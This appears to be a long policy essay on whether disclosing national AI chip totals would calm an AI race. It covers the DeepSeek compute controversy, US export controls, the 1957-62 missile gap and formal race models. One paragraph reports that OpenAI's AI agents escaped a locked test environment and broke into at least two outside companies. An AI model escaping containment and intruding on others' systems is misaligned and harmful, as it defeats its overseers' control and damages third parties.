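The newspaper said the two measures were not directly comparable, but the headline still suggested that China was thousands of times stronger than previously thought. If Washington had published a national total in the same unit, the obvious comparison would have been with that total, and the story would have been that China was far behind.

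DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, had already tested the reaction to a modest figure in the winter of 2024–25. In December 2024 it released a model called V3 with a detailed report on its training. It reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or just under two months. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that cost about $5.6 million. The H800 was Nvidia's version of the H100 designed to comply with the American export rules of 2022. It had the same arithmetic speed but slower connections between chips, so the cluster was equivalent to only about 2,000 H100s. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality that took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, 11 times as many.

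Investors paid little attention until January 20, 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model based on V3 that matched OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, cutting its market value by close to $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any American company (NBC DFW, *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*). The Nasdaq fell by more than 3 per cent, and shares in power companies fell too (McKenna, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*). Constellation Energy, which had been expected to profit from new data centres, lost a fifth of its value.

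McKenna's *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (2025) quotes several prominent Americans who thought DeepSeek was hiding chips. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and couldn't talk about them because of the export controls. Elon Musk replied "Obviously". Ted Mortonson, a strategist at the investment firm Baird, doubted that H800s were good enough for the job and added that he put little trust in what Chinese companies said.

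In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) gave a more careful estimate for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, but that only about 10,000 were H100s and another 10,000 were H800s. If the other 30,000 were all H20s, the stock was equivalent to about 24,500 H100s, half of what Wang had claimed but 12 times the size of the cluster in DeepSeek's report.

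Both numbers could be right, because they measure different things. DeepSeek reported the chips it used for one training run, while SemiAnalysis estimated all the chips that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared for research, training and serving users. SemiAnalysis put the total cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek's report said that its own cost figure left out earlier research and experiments, so much of the argument over whether it had lied was about a total it had never given. A national declaration would cause the same confusion if it didn't specify which chips it covered.

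Outsiders could partly check the figure for the run. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates the computation from the size of the model and the amount of training data. For each token, or fragment of text, V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. DeepSeek said it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The declared cluster could have performed about 1.5 × 10^25 in 55 days at its full 8-bit speed. DeepSeek would have needed only 23 per cent of that capacity, which is unimpressive but plausible for a model of this type. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting and thought the declared chip-hours were, if anything, high.

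This check shows that the account is consistent, but not that it is true. Anyone could confirm the number of parameters by downloading the model, but the amount of training data was DeepSeek's own figure, and nobody could tell from the finished model which chips had trained it. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) concluded that the company's methods would have worked on H800s, but that nobody could independently confirm that it had used them. It suggested looking at power consumption, materials and staffing instead.

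Better evidence came later from one of DeepSeek's critics. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China accused the company of subverting export controls (*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025). Nine months later the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, cited Nvidia's records of helping DeepSeek get more out of its H800s, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). Moolenaar was complaining about Nvidia, but the records support DeepSeek's account of its hardware. They don't rule out that DeepSeek also had other chips.

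By then the suspicion was about DeepSeek's next model. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a report that smugglers had dismantled servers with Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, and shipped them to China for the company. In February 2026 a senior American official said that DeepSeek had trained the model on Blackwells and would remove the technical signs of it, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* reported that the official also expected the company to claim it had used Huawei's chips, so Washington was rejecting that claim before DeepSeek had made it.

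If the official was right, the distrust was reasonable. It would also extend to a declaration by the Chinese government. Beijing would have to either include its smuggled chips, confirming that American controls had failed, or omit them and publish a figure that American officials would consider false. A low total would therefore be harder to believe than a high one. Inspectors could verify the count at the sites they visited, but not at undeclared sites.

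### Fewer chips, better methods

The low figure also alarmed people who, unlike Wang and Musk, believed it. The investors who sold Nvidia shares feared that developers would need fewer chips if DeepSeek could train a good model with so little hardware. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the company's success a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

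A developer's capabilities depend roughly on its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Anyone who has tested its model already knows the result. If the developer turns out to have a tenth of the compute an observer had assumed, its methods must be ten times as efficient as the observer thought, and the model is just as capable as before. An efficient rival may even look more dangerous, because it would get more out of every additional chip.

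A declaration of China's chip total can calm only fears about things that nobody can observe in released models, such as a secret model, a reserve of chips for a very large training run, or the number of copies that China could run at once. The best Chinese models are only months behind American ones, and a declaration wouldn't make them any weaker, so a good part of American anxiety would remain even if the total were very low.

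V3 was also less surprising than it looked. It showed the usual yearly gain in efficiency, this time from a Chinese company. Epoch AI attributed the difference between V3 and Meta's models to known improvements in method, and SemiAnalysis pointed out that GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that V3 beat, was by then more than half a year old.

R1 had a confusing effect on American policy. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes a swing in Washington's mood from "extreme confidence to creeping self-doubt" in one week. On January 13 the Commerce Department published a plan to control the worldwide distribution of AI chips, and R1 appeared on January 20. Rhodium expected the ban on sales to China to widen to weaker chips. The Trump administration did block H20 sales in April, but allowed them again in July.

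Analysts drew opposite lessons from the same disclosure. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argued for stronger controls, partly because DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had named the chip embargo as the company's main constraint. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to be more efficient. Its objection was not that China was too weak for controls to be necessary.

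### What a reassured leader would do

If Washington received a figure it believed and concluded that its lead was safe, it could relax its export controls, press its advantage, or slow down and spend more on safety. The hopeful case for disclosure depends on Washington choosing some form of restraint. The American debate of 2026 gives some idea of how likely that is, since most participants already assumed that the US had a large lead in compute.

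In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to allow sales of the H200, a chip with over six times the processing power of the H20. This was the most important relaxation of the controls so far. McGuire argues that the decision rested partly on a belief that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor, which would make the controls less useful. By that reasoning, correcting an inflated estimate of Huawei would lead Washington to tighten its controls. McGuire himself uses the low Chinese figures to argue that the controls work and should stay.

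McGuire also calculated that if Nvidia exported 3 million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the shipment would equal 3 million H100e, more than the official total for all of China in September 2026. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the chips equally, each would get 750,000. Adding the shipment to China's stock at the end of 2025 would cut the American lead from about seven to one to less than three to one, though American stocks have also grown a great deal since then.

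McGuire assumed sales of 3 million, but actual sales have been far lower. China had received no H200s by April, according to Feith, and orders were still few in November. The calculation still shows why a lead of seven to one might not make an American official generous, since a single year of large sales could remove more than half of it.

In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued for pressing the American advantage in compute. Anthropic says the United States and its allies already have a substantial lead, but Chinese developers stay close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. If Washington closed these routes, it might "lock in" a 12-to-24-month lead in model capability. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. It expects the advantage to compound, because more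 compute allows more experiments.

Anthropic's argument is partly about safety. It says that in a close race, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A large lead would ease that pressure and give democracies time to set rules. Anthropic also believes that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. It notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of the previous year.

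The argument for a margin of safety is plausible, but it works only if American developers use the margin. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, American models are one to two years ahead and the lead is growing, but the scenario includes no slowdown by the developers. American companies also compete with one another, so a large lead over China would not by itself give any of them time for more tests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but not to dismiss it.

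Someone who accepts this view would see a verified Chinese total as a reason for more pressure. Feith told the senators that compute was China's "principal chokepoint" and that the American advantage would last only if policy preserved it. A lower Chinese figure makes the chokepoint look more effective. Neither Feith nor Anthropic proposes a compute ratio at which Washington should stop increasing the pressure.

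In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on July 28, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing "automated AI development". They reasoned that AI may soon take over much of the work of AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They said society might need more time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the number of signatories passed 1,200 within a day. It later passed 1,300.

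The signatories didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, and their statement doesn't depend on how many chips China has. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone held back. Knowing a rival's strength doesn't resolve this dilemma, because each company also needs some assurance that the others will slow down, and that requires continuous checks on how they use their chips.

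OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have changed his mind more because of an accident than because of any estimate of China's strength. A week before the statement appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, and later that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. OpenAI was reacting to a danger in its own systems and had no new information about its rivals.

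Pressing the advantage and pacing are easier to combine than they seem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the July statement two months after the company published its case for a longer lead. A lead provides time, and the tools in the statement would let developers use that time without giving a competitor the advantage. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, combines both approaches in its recommendations, which include stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to gain "time and leverage", research on verification, and talks with China to prepare joint measures.

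IFP also defines pacing more narrowly than a general slowdown. The government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to create severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research or to applications of existing models. AI might still improve faster than it does now. Because the chips would stay in use, the proposal would cost less than idling data centres. It would also be harder to check, since inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

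How long officials think the United States could safely hold back depends on whether they trust the 13 months implied by the chip ratio or the three-month gap between released models. A verified chip total would strengthen confidence in the ratio but would not change the three-month gap, so an official who worries mainly about the models would still see very little room for a pause.

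## The missile gap and its public correction, 1957 to 1962

Between 1957 and 1961, many American officials and voters believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that could carry a nuclear warhead from one country to the other in about half an hour. The missile gap actually favored the United States, as the Kennedy administration announced in October 1961. A year later, the two countries came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. This is the closest historical case to a leading state publicly revealing how far behind its rival was.

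### Boasts and guesses

The Soviet Union exaggerated real successes in rocketry. It tested the first ICBM in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October on the same type of rocket. In November, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told American publisher William Randolph Hearst Jr. that his country had "the absolute weapon". In January 1960 he told the Soviet parliament that its opponents had fewer rockets and might "sooner or later draw even with us". The CIA's *Soviet Public Statements Bearing on Anti-Missile Defense* (1961) includes both statements.

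The weakness Khrushchev was hiding was partly his own choice. The historian Tim Naftali explained in the JFK Library panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that Khrushchev decided in late 1959 to cut conventional forces, spend more on consumer goods and rely on missiles that would take years to develop. He feared that the Americans would exploit this weakness in the meantime if they knew about it. The Soviet air force had already tried to exaggerate its strength in 1955 by flying the same bombers past foreign military attachés several times at an air show.

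American intelligence had few ways to check how many missiles the Soviets had. According to *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David, 2020), it missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the period, including the first ICBM tests and Sputnik. U-2 spy planes photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and their flights over it ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960.

In December 1957 the CIA (1957) estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs about a year after the first entered service, and 500 within two or three years. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* noted that the 1958 estimate allowed for 500 by 1962, or possibly 1961. On the JFK Library panel, the journalist Fred Kaplan recalled that analysts had earlier predicted the same number of Soviet bombers by 1961. When CIA economists showed that the factories couldn't be building that many bombers,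 believers in the threat concluded that Moscow was building missiles instead and reused the figure of 500 for those.

By February 1960 the forecast for mid-1961 had fallen to between 140 and 200 missiles on launchers. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, a declassified estimate published by the Office of the Historian in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States* series, also records the dissents. Army and Navy intelligence chose the bottom of the range. The majority expected 350 to 450 missiles in 1963. The Air Force's intelligence chief was near the top of the range for 1961 but expected 640 missiles by mid-1963 and 880 a year later, because he believed Moscow wanted "decisive military superiority".

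The disagreement was mostly about Soviet intentions, because analysts had so little to count. In August 1960, they still could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the known test range. They tried to calculate how many missiles Soviet planners would need to cripple American bomber bases in one salvo, but the answer varied too much with the assumptions to be useful. They drew up three possible Soviet programmes, with 200, 400 and 700 launchers by mid-1963. The CIA's director favoured 400, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200.

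In a footnote to that estimate (*Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, Office of the Historian), the Army's intelligence chief argued that the failure to find evidence was itself evidence, and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". This now looks like the best objection, but few people listened. The Air Force stood to gain from a large Soviet threat, since it would operate most of the missiles built in response, but Kaplan said officials also discounted the Army and Navy's low estimates because those services had their own budgets to protect.

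Politicians argued about the figures without knowing the evidence behind them. In early 1960 Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, refused to discuss the latest estimate with senators. It credited the Soviet Union with 35 missiles, while the United States had 12 Atlas missiles at the time. Stuart Symington, a senator who believed in the gap, then asked Dulles to divide 36 by 12. The next day's *New York Times* reported that Dulles had conceded a three-to-one Soviet advantage, the historian John Prados told an audience at the JFK Library. President Dwight Eisenhower doubted the gap but could not explain why without revealing the U-2. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap that autumn and won the presidency.

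Fear of a missile gap contributed to the American decision to put missiles in Europe, according to the Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*. These included the Jupiters in Turkey, within range of the Soviet Union. The fear also gave the Air Force and its supporters in Congress a strong argument for a large force of Minutemen, the new American ICBMs.

### What the satellites found

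In August 1960 the CIA recovered its first film from Corona, a satellite that photographed Soviet territory and dropped the film in a capsule for an aircraft to catch. Analysts learned what to look for by comparing the pictures with the Soviet test ranges, whose launch pads closely resembled those in the field. By the summer of 1961 they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They found five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, including two in places nobody had suspected, and ruled out many suspected sites.

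Before the new evidence arrived, the official estimate for mid-1961 was 50 to 100 launchers, while individual views ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a declassified paper published by the Office of the Historian. In September the agencies cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 and said the number would not rise much in the following months.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs expected or reported for 1961 |
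|---|---|
| 1958 | possibly 500 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Actual number | 4 |

Kaplan and Prados give the actual number. Even the Army and Navy's forecast of about 140 was 35 times too high. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the original estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", which is fair to the analysts' method but understates how wrong the estimates were.

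The September estimate, the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, did not lower the figure for medium-range missile launchers. Analysts still credited the Soviet Union with 250 to 300 of them, most aimed at Europe. The Soviet Union was therefore weak only in missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet soil.

The United States had several dozen ICBMs that autumn, five or six Polaris submarines with 16 missiles each, and about 600 heavy bombers, compared with an estimated 150 Soviet bombers.

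The pictures did not convince everyone. The Air Force's intelligence chief still estimated that about 50 launchers were operational and predicted 250 by mid-1963. According to Kaplan, Air Force officers continued for years to show slides of large buildings in remote places, including a medieval tower in Siberia, and to suggest that each could contain an ICBM. Anyone who verifies a chip declaration will have the same problem, because an overhead picture of a warehouse shows even less than one of a launch pad.

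### The speech at Hot Springs

The Kennedy administration knew the United States was ahead in missiles well before it began a campaign to publicise this. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told the broadcaster WGBH that by February or March 1961 he and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had concluded that the gap was in America's favour. McNamara told reporters this at an informal meeting. The story embarrassed the White House, since Kennedy had just won the election claiming the opposite, but it faded within days.

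By October the administration had a stronger reason to speak. Khrushchev was threatending to sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would end the right of American, British and French troops to stay in West Berlin. East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall in August. On October 17, at a Communist Party congress in Moscow, Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would soon explode a 50-megaton bomb.

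Gilpatric told businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia, on October 21 that the United States had 600 heavy bombers, many more medium bombers that could reach the Soviet Union by refuelling in the air, and nuclear delivery vehicles "in the tens of thousands", counting short-range weapons. He said any enemy move that led the United States to use this force would be "an act of self-destruction". His key comparison, excerpted in Time's *Our Real Strength*, was that after a Soviet surprise attack the United States could still strike back with a force "at least as extensive as what the Soviets can deliver by striking first".

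Gilpatric did not say how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but he made clear that the US government knew. He said the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value, according to Realtime1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman Anyone Who Attacks U.S. Will Be Destroyed*. He also announced that the United States was speeding up deliveries of Polaris submarines and expanding its capacity to make Minuteman missiles. Soviet leaders thus learned that they were behind, that the Americans knew it, and that the gap was about to widen.

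The speech was deliberate policy. Kennedy read it in advance, his national security adviser McGeorge Bundy drafted parts of it, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk made changes. Gilpatric said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986) that the administration wanted to convince Moscow that it would meet any threat to Berlin, and to get its NATO allies to accept a strategy that relied more on conventional forces. He flew to Europe immediately after the speech and found his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier because the figures were public.

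In the Atlantic Council's *Berlin 1961*, Fred Kempe describes a more personal contest. Kennedy worried that Khrushchev might move against Berlin before American reinforcements were ready, and wanted the message to reach him in the middle of the party congress. Kennedy could have sent it privately through a secret channel to Khrushchev, but Naftali said that nobody in the administration's recorded discussions seems to have suggested doing so.

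During the Berlin crisis, Khrushchev dropped his deadline for the treaty on October 17, four days before Gilpatric spoke, according to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the Pentagon official Paul Nitze. The speech therefore could not have caused that decision, though American superiority itself may have influenced it.

The Soviet Union replied publicly on October 23. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the organisers of the congress brought forward the speech of the defence minister, Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, who called Gilpatric's speech "petty" and said the threat did not frighten the Soviet Union. He also made another exaggerated claim, that Soviet scientists had solved the problem of destroying missiles in flight. The CIA noticed that he did not explain how, and that a Bulgarian military newspaper soon interpreted him to mean that no such defence yet existed.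 Four days after Malinovsky's speech, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a crossing point in Berlin, although the immediate cause was a dispute over access to the city.

### Why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba

Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba in May 1962, seven months after the speech. According to another Weapons and Warfare account, he planned to send 36 R-12 missiles with 24 launchers and 24 R-14 missiles with 16 launchers. The R-12 could fly about 2,000 kilometres and the R-14 about twice as far, so both could reach the continental United States from Cuba but not from the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had plenty of medium-range missiles but very few ICBMs, and moving some of the medium-range missiles to Cuba was a quick way to make up the shortage. The 40 planned launchers exceeded the total number of ICBM launchers that American analysts had estimated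 in September 1961 that the Soviet Union had.

Naftali gives the most direct evidence that exposure mattered. In 2011, drawing on records the Russian government had released about eight years earlier, he said that Khrushchev told the Presidium, the party's ruling committee, that the Americans were now playing the Soviet game of negotiating from a "position of strength". By Naftali's account, Khrushchev concluded that war was possible, and that if the myth of Soviet missiles no longer frightened Washington, he would use pressure around the world to frighten it instead. Naftali believes this led to the Cuban missile crisis.

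Soviet fear of an American attack had some basis. The American Prospect's *Did the U.S. Military Plan a Nuclear First Strike for 1963?* (1994) describes a July 1961 briefing at which military and intelligence leaders gave Kennedy an assessment of plans for such an attack. Some of these leaders apparently thought that American missile superiority might allow a successful first strike in late 1963. On October 10, in a White House meeting about Berlin, Nitze argued that if the United States was moving towards nuclear war it should consider striking first, and that it could then "in some real sense be victorious". Eleven days later the same government claimed superiority, which would not necessarily have reassured the Soviets.

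The timing suggests a link, but Khrushchev knew his country was behind long before Gilpatric said so. He also had a source in the Pentagon, the army officer William Whalen, who had access to American intelligence estimates. Other American actions could also have provoked him. *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* (Schwarz, 2013), a review of the historian Sheldon Stern's work, treats the Jupiter missiles as a key reason for the decision to put Soviet missiles in Cuba, and reports that Khrushchev complained in May 1962 that the Americans had "surrounded us with bases". By that account, he was responding to missiles whose deployment was no secret, and would have had the same grievance without Gilpatric's speech.

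Khrushchev's own explanation, given in December 1962, was that the weapons were in Cuba to help the island restrain aggression, according to a newspaper report in the archive Papers Past. He had an obvious interest in saying so after a humiliating withdrawal, but Cuba was in real danger. The United States had organised the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961, and at a meeting the following month Admiral Arleigh Burke recorded the conclusion that "sooner or later we probably would have to intervene in Cuba". Defending an island does not obviously require missiles that can destroy Washington, but a government that expects a much stronger neighbour to invade might well want them.

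The case for Berlin as a motive rests on how closely both governments connected it with Cuba. The minutes in the National Security Archive's *Session of 22-23 October 1962* (2022) list Cuba and Berlin under a single item on the Presidium's agenda as the crisis broke. Gilpatric later told WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he did not consider the Cuban missiles a major strategic move, but thought they would greatly complicate American efforts in Berlin and NATO. Khrushchev also meant to reveal the missiles after the American elections in November, when he could have reopened the Berlin question from a stronger position. But the minutes are weak evidence of his thinking in May, because by October each side was wondering where the other would retaliate.

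These explanations are more compatible than the debate between their supporters suggests. To deter an invasion of Cuba or press the West over Berlin, Khrushchev needed Washington to believe that he could do serious damage to the United States. Until 1961, imaginary ICBMs helped sustain that belief at almost no cost. Once the Americans had publicly dismissed them, he needed real missiles within range, and placing them in Cuba was the fastest way to get them. Exposure was therefore probably a contributing cause of the deployment, mainly because it ended the bluff's usefulness. It is much harder to show that he would have kept the missiles at home if the bluff had not been exposed.

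In August 1962, senior American officials sent Kennedy a report suggesting almost the opposite danger. They thought Moscow had been cautious while its capability existed "mainly in their opponents' minds", and might take more risks now that the capability was real and growing. On this view, a weaker rival is most dangerous while it is catching up. Soviet ships were already carrying missiles to Cuba when Kennedy received the report, but that does not show whether Moscow sent them out of confidence or fear.

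Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein put more of the blame on American threats. According to a Publishers Weekly review of their book *We All Lost the Cold War*, they conclude that deterrence in 1962 provoked the Soviet Union more than it restrained it. Their conclusion covers the Jupiter missiles and the military build-up as well as the speech, so it cannot isolate the effect of publishing the facts.

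### Both sides kept building

In October 1962 the United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,000, as Barton Bernstein wrote for the Arms Control Association. Ten years later, the Soviet Union had 1,527 ICBM launchers, 516 missile launchers on submarines and 195 heavy bombers and tankers, according to a declassified estimate on the website The Black Vault. It had overtaken the United States in ICBM launchers. The United States had 1,054, the same number it would declare in 1979.

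Part of this growth would have happened anyway. In the September 1961 estimate, written a month before the speech, analysts judged that Moscow had probably been developing a better ICBM since about 1958 and wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. They expected 75 to 125 by mid-1963 and thought that 100 to 150 a year would be feasible after that. If the force had about 100 launchers in mid-1963, it grew by about 150 a year on average until October 1972. The exposure of 1961 and the retreat from Cuba did not start the programme, but they may have made Soviet leaders more willing to pay for such a pace.

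American analysts then went from overestimating Soviet forces to underestimating them. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* says that estimates in the 1960s tended to be too low because analysts did not recognise how much the Soviet leadership would sacrifice to match the United States. The analysts had an accurate count of existing missiles from satellites, but they could not tell from it how many more the Soviet Union would decide to build.

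The United States did not slow down much either. The Air Force first wanted several thousand Minutemen, then reduced its request to 2,000. After months of argument, McNamara recommended 1,000. The Air Force tried to bypass him by persuading the secretary of labor, who had gone to settle strikes at the missile sites, to take its case to Kennedy, who ignored the appeal. Better intelligence may have helped McNamara keep the number at 1,000, but that was still 250 times the number of Soviet ICBMs in 1961.

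According to Naftali, Kennedy asked McNamara why the United States had to buy so many missiles when the Soviets had fewer than expected. The reason was mostly political, as nobody wanted to be responsible for a small programme if Moscow began a large one and pulled ahead four years later. Kaplan thinks the 1,000 missiles may have spurred the Soviet Union to match them, but he notes that others believe it would have built as many anyway.

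The correction showed that the threat of a surprise attack was small, which led officials in Washington to see Soviet support for revolutionaries in poorer countries as a bigger danger. To prepare for that threat, the administration set up a special group on counterinsurgency in early 1962. It also continued to expand its conventional forces.

### Separating secrecy, disclosure and delivery

Secrecy did the most damage before 1961, but it created the belief in a missile gap only in combination with Khrushchev's boasts, which real rocket launches made credible. The United States responded with a build-up that worsened his actual position. Washington also sent the Jupiters partly out of fear of missiles that did not exist, and their arrival became one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba. The Cuban crisis was therefore partly a late result of secrecy, and possibly also a result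 of disclosure.

Accurate information reduced the fear of a surprise attack, but most of this benefit came when the satellite pictures reached officials in Washington, before Gilpatric said anything in public. The same pictures encouraged people who thought the United States could win a nuclear war by striking first. Both effects would have occurred even if Kennedy had kept the new estimate secret.

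Because the announcement was public, it also reassured NATO governments that the United States could protect them, and it corrected a belief that had distorted an American election. But it embarrassed Khrushchev at a congress where he was already quarrelling with the Chinese delegation and denouncing domestic critics. A private message would have spared him that embarrassment while still showing him that his bluff no longer worked. He would have had much the same strategic reason to want missiles in Cuba, but less reason to prove something in public.

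The content of the speech may have mattered as much as its publicity. Gilpatric presented American superiority as a warning and said that it would grow. He offered no limit on the new missiles and asked for no Soviet figure in return. A trailing state would conclude from this that waiting will make its position worse. Khrushchev would have had a reason to wait if Gilpatric had combined the same facts with a cap on Minutemen, but Kennedy never tried this, so we cannot know whether it would have worked.

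### How far chips resemble missiles

An ICBM on a launcher is a finished weapon with one use, and a missile's value depends heavily on where it is, so Khrushchev could threaten Washington with medium-range missiles by shipping them to Cuba. Moving an AI accelerator closer to the United States does not make it calculate faster, and it has to run software for months before it produces anything the military might want. A government embarrassed by a compute declaration would therefore have fewer ways to respond within a year than Khrushchev had.

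Governments also have less control over AI chips than they had over missiles. Khrushchev could send Soviet missiles to Cuba, and McNamara could settle on 1,000 Minutemen, but private companies buy most American AI chips. The Soviet Union could build its own missiles once it chose to pay for them, whereas China's chip production depends partly on equipment that foreign governments can withhold. The Soviet recovery of the 1960s is therefore weak evidence of how fast China could catch up.

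Above all, Gilpatric discredited a Soviet claim to be ahead. A declared compute total would not discredit any similar claim by China, which already ranks itself second, and much of the gap is already public.

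## What models and experiments say about a race with a known gap

In most formal models of a technology race, the leader takes fewer risks when both sides know it is far ahead, and more when they know the race is close. The missile gap cannot confirm or refute this prediction, because Khrushchev and Kennedy were reacting to many things at once. The models isolate the effect of information by leaving out nearly everything else. They mostly concern accident risk, and in most of them neither side can build more chips.

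### A race in which safety costs speed

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents the model that deals most directly with disclosure. Two states race to be the first to use a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a fixed capability *x*, which represents everything it brings to the race, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety slows a state by one unit, so its performance is *x* − *s*. The winner uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally.

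A state values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. If the rival wins safely, the state gets 1 − η, where η (eta) is the enmity between them. At η = 0.9, the rival's safe victory is worth only 0.1 to the state, which is almost as bad as a disaster.

Luck also affects who wins. A state whose performance is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 55 per cent of the time at *m* = 2 and 88 per cent at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the race becomes winner-take-all, and any lead guarantees a win.

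Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which states have different information about capability. With private information, each state knows its own capability but knows only that its rival's lies between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. With public information, each state knows both capabilities. If the states exchanged truthful declarations that revealed capability, they would move from private to public information.

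### The winner-take-all case

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already solved the winner-take-all version in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), and their formulas are simple enough to work by hand.

With public information, the leader chooses its safety level by working out how the laggard would respond. Suppose the leader is ahead by a gap Δ and chooses safety *s*. To win, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which makes winning worth roughly *s* − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − η)*s*. These two payoffs are equal at *s* = Δ/η, which is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the laggard a reason to undercut it and win. When the gap is larger than η, the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

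When capabilities are private, a state can't tell how close its rival is, so it chooses its safety level *s* based only on its own capability *x*. It sets *s* = *x* / (1 + η), or chooses complete safety if *x* is above 1 + η. A very capable state is probably ahead already, so it gains little from reducing safety and would be the one to suffer if it won unsafely.

With η = 0.9, a maximum capability of 2, and a leader at 1.2, the leader's safety under private information is 1.2 / 1.9 = 0.63, so the risk of a disaster is 0.37 whatever the laggard's capability. Under public information, the leader's safety depends on the laggard's capability. It is 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78 if the laggard is at 0.5, but only 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11 if the laggard is at 1.1.

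| Disaster risk | Laggard at 0.5 | Laggard at 1.1 | Average over all possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Public information | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.38 |

Publicity therefore raises the risk on average but lowers it when the gap is wide. Comparing the two formulas shows that, for a leader whose capability is below 1 + η, publicity lowers the risk if the leader is more than 1 + η times as capable as the laggard, or 1.9 times in this example. A little under half of all possible pairs meet this condition. The average risk still rises because publicity adds more risk in close races than it removes in lopsided ones.

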